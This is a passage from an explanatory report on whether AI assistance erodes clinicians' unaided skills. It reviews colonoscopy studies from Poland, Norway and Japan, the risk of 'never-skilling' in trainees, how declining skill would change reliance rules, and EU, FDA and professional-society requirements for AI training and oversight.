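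The researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after it was introduced. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In roughly the three months after, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. On days when the AI was on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the original rate, but after adjustment the difference could be due to chance.

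The study had no comparison centres that never got the AI, so another change that winter, such as a heavier workload, could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors who hurried would find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

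The patients may have differed too. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, but they didn't know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which regression to the mean could partly explain. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, but these are too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

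In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Budzyń and two colleagues called the study "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to their critics.

One of the letters they were answering, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, came from Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), who accept the finding but interpret it differently. They argue that doctors who have a reliable tool for a task practise that task less and turn their attention to other parts of the job. In their view, this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is unavailable or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling periods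 of practice with the AI switched off.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

A larger Norwegian trial found no clear decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

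| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Their later figure was also higher, at 36.3%, but by then they were seeing a different mix of patients, including older ones, and the gain almost disappeared after adjustment. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started.

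This doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one, or a rise of about two. The trial was also too small. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a five-point change, but the standard formula gives about twice that number. The phases also always came in the same order, and the less experienced doctors' last phase was well over a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some decline.

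Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to an AI may pay less attention on a day without it, but recover once it is permanently removed. This would fit both studies, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the danger in a hospital would be greatest during a temporary outage.

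According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), a Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years also found no decline. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Three years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill here too.

### Trainees who never learn to work without AI

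Trainees may face a different problem, that of never acquiring the skill at all. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling" and suggests that trainees read each image before they see the AI's assessment. The evidence is thin. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with an AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

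*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials, calls for future research to prioritise how well endoscopists perform without AI after training with it. There is even less evidence in diagnostic imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, found no direct evidence about loss of skill in their profession.

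### How a loss of skill would outdate the rules

Every reliance rule compares the AI with the clinician, so a rule can become wrong even if the AI never changes. If radiologists' unaided accuracy on the 200 portable X-rays fell from 85% to 65%, they would get 130 right, while the AI would still get 140. The rule to ignore the AI on these X-rays would reverse once the radiologists' accuracy fell below the AI's 70%. The human accuracy figures on the human-AI card would also be out of date.

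Clinicians' skills would probably fade fastest on cases where the course tells them to follow the AI, because they would stop working those cases out for themselves. A rule to ignore the AI keeps them in practice. So a hospital that finds a decline in skill shouldn't just rewrite the rule to favour the AI, which would reduce practice further and leave radiologists less able to notice when the tool fails. It may do better to restore the skill first, with unaided reading and feedback.

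The first answers in the reliance test show unaided accuracy, so the hospital needs no separate examination. But a gradual decline is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall as large as the Polish one, a centre would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before and another 800 after. One radiologist's yearly test of 100 cases could reveal only a very large loss, while a department's pooled results might reveal a moderate one.

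### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring onboarding. As adopted in 2024, it obliged organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", taking account of their training and the setting. General AI education could satisfy that. The Act requires more for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic AI. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard their output. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

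An amendment changed the timetable in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment would also have replaced the literacy duty on organisations with a duty on governments to encourage training, so a hospital should check the final wording before it treats general AI training as compulsory or optional.

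For software that helps doctors detect abnormalities in medical images, the US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to provide labelling that describes the intended users, their training, how they should read images with the tool, and situations in which it may fail. Manufacturers must also test whether doctors perform better with the software. A hospital can use this information in a course, but these rules don't require it to run one or to test its own radiologists.

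### What professional bodies advise

The multi-society statement is only advisory, but it describes something much closer to onboarding than either set of rules does. Brady and colleagues recommend identifying the situations in which an AI may fail and covering them in training, educating radiologists for as long as they use the tool, and training new staff as they arrive. They hold vendors and hospital leaders jointly responsible for keeping users competent. They also advise collecting "WOW cases", impressive findings that show the AI's value, along with examples of its false alarms and, where possible, its misses.

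More recent guidance comes from individual specialties. Pedersen and colleagues cite a curriculum from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy for using AI safely in endoscopy. The sonography review advises keeping up unaided scanning skills while adding education about AI.

Neither the EU Act nor the American device rules specify a test of an individual clinician's reliance on AI. The multi-society statement recommends measuring the accuracy of the radiologist and the AI together and giving radiologists feedback on it. This is useful, but the joint accuracy doesn't show whether a radiologist relies on the AI too much or too little.
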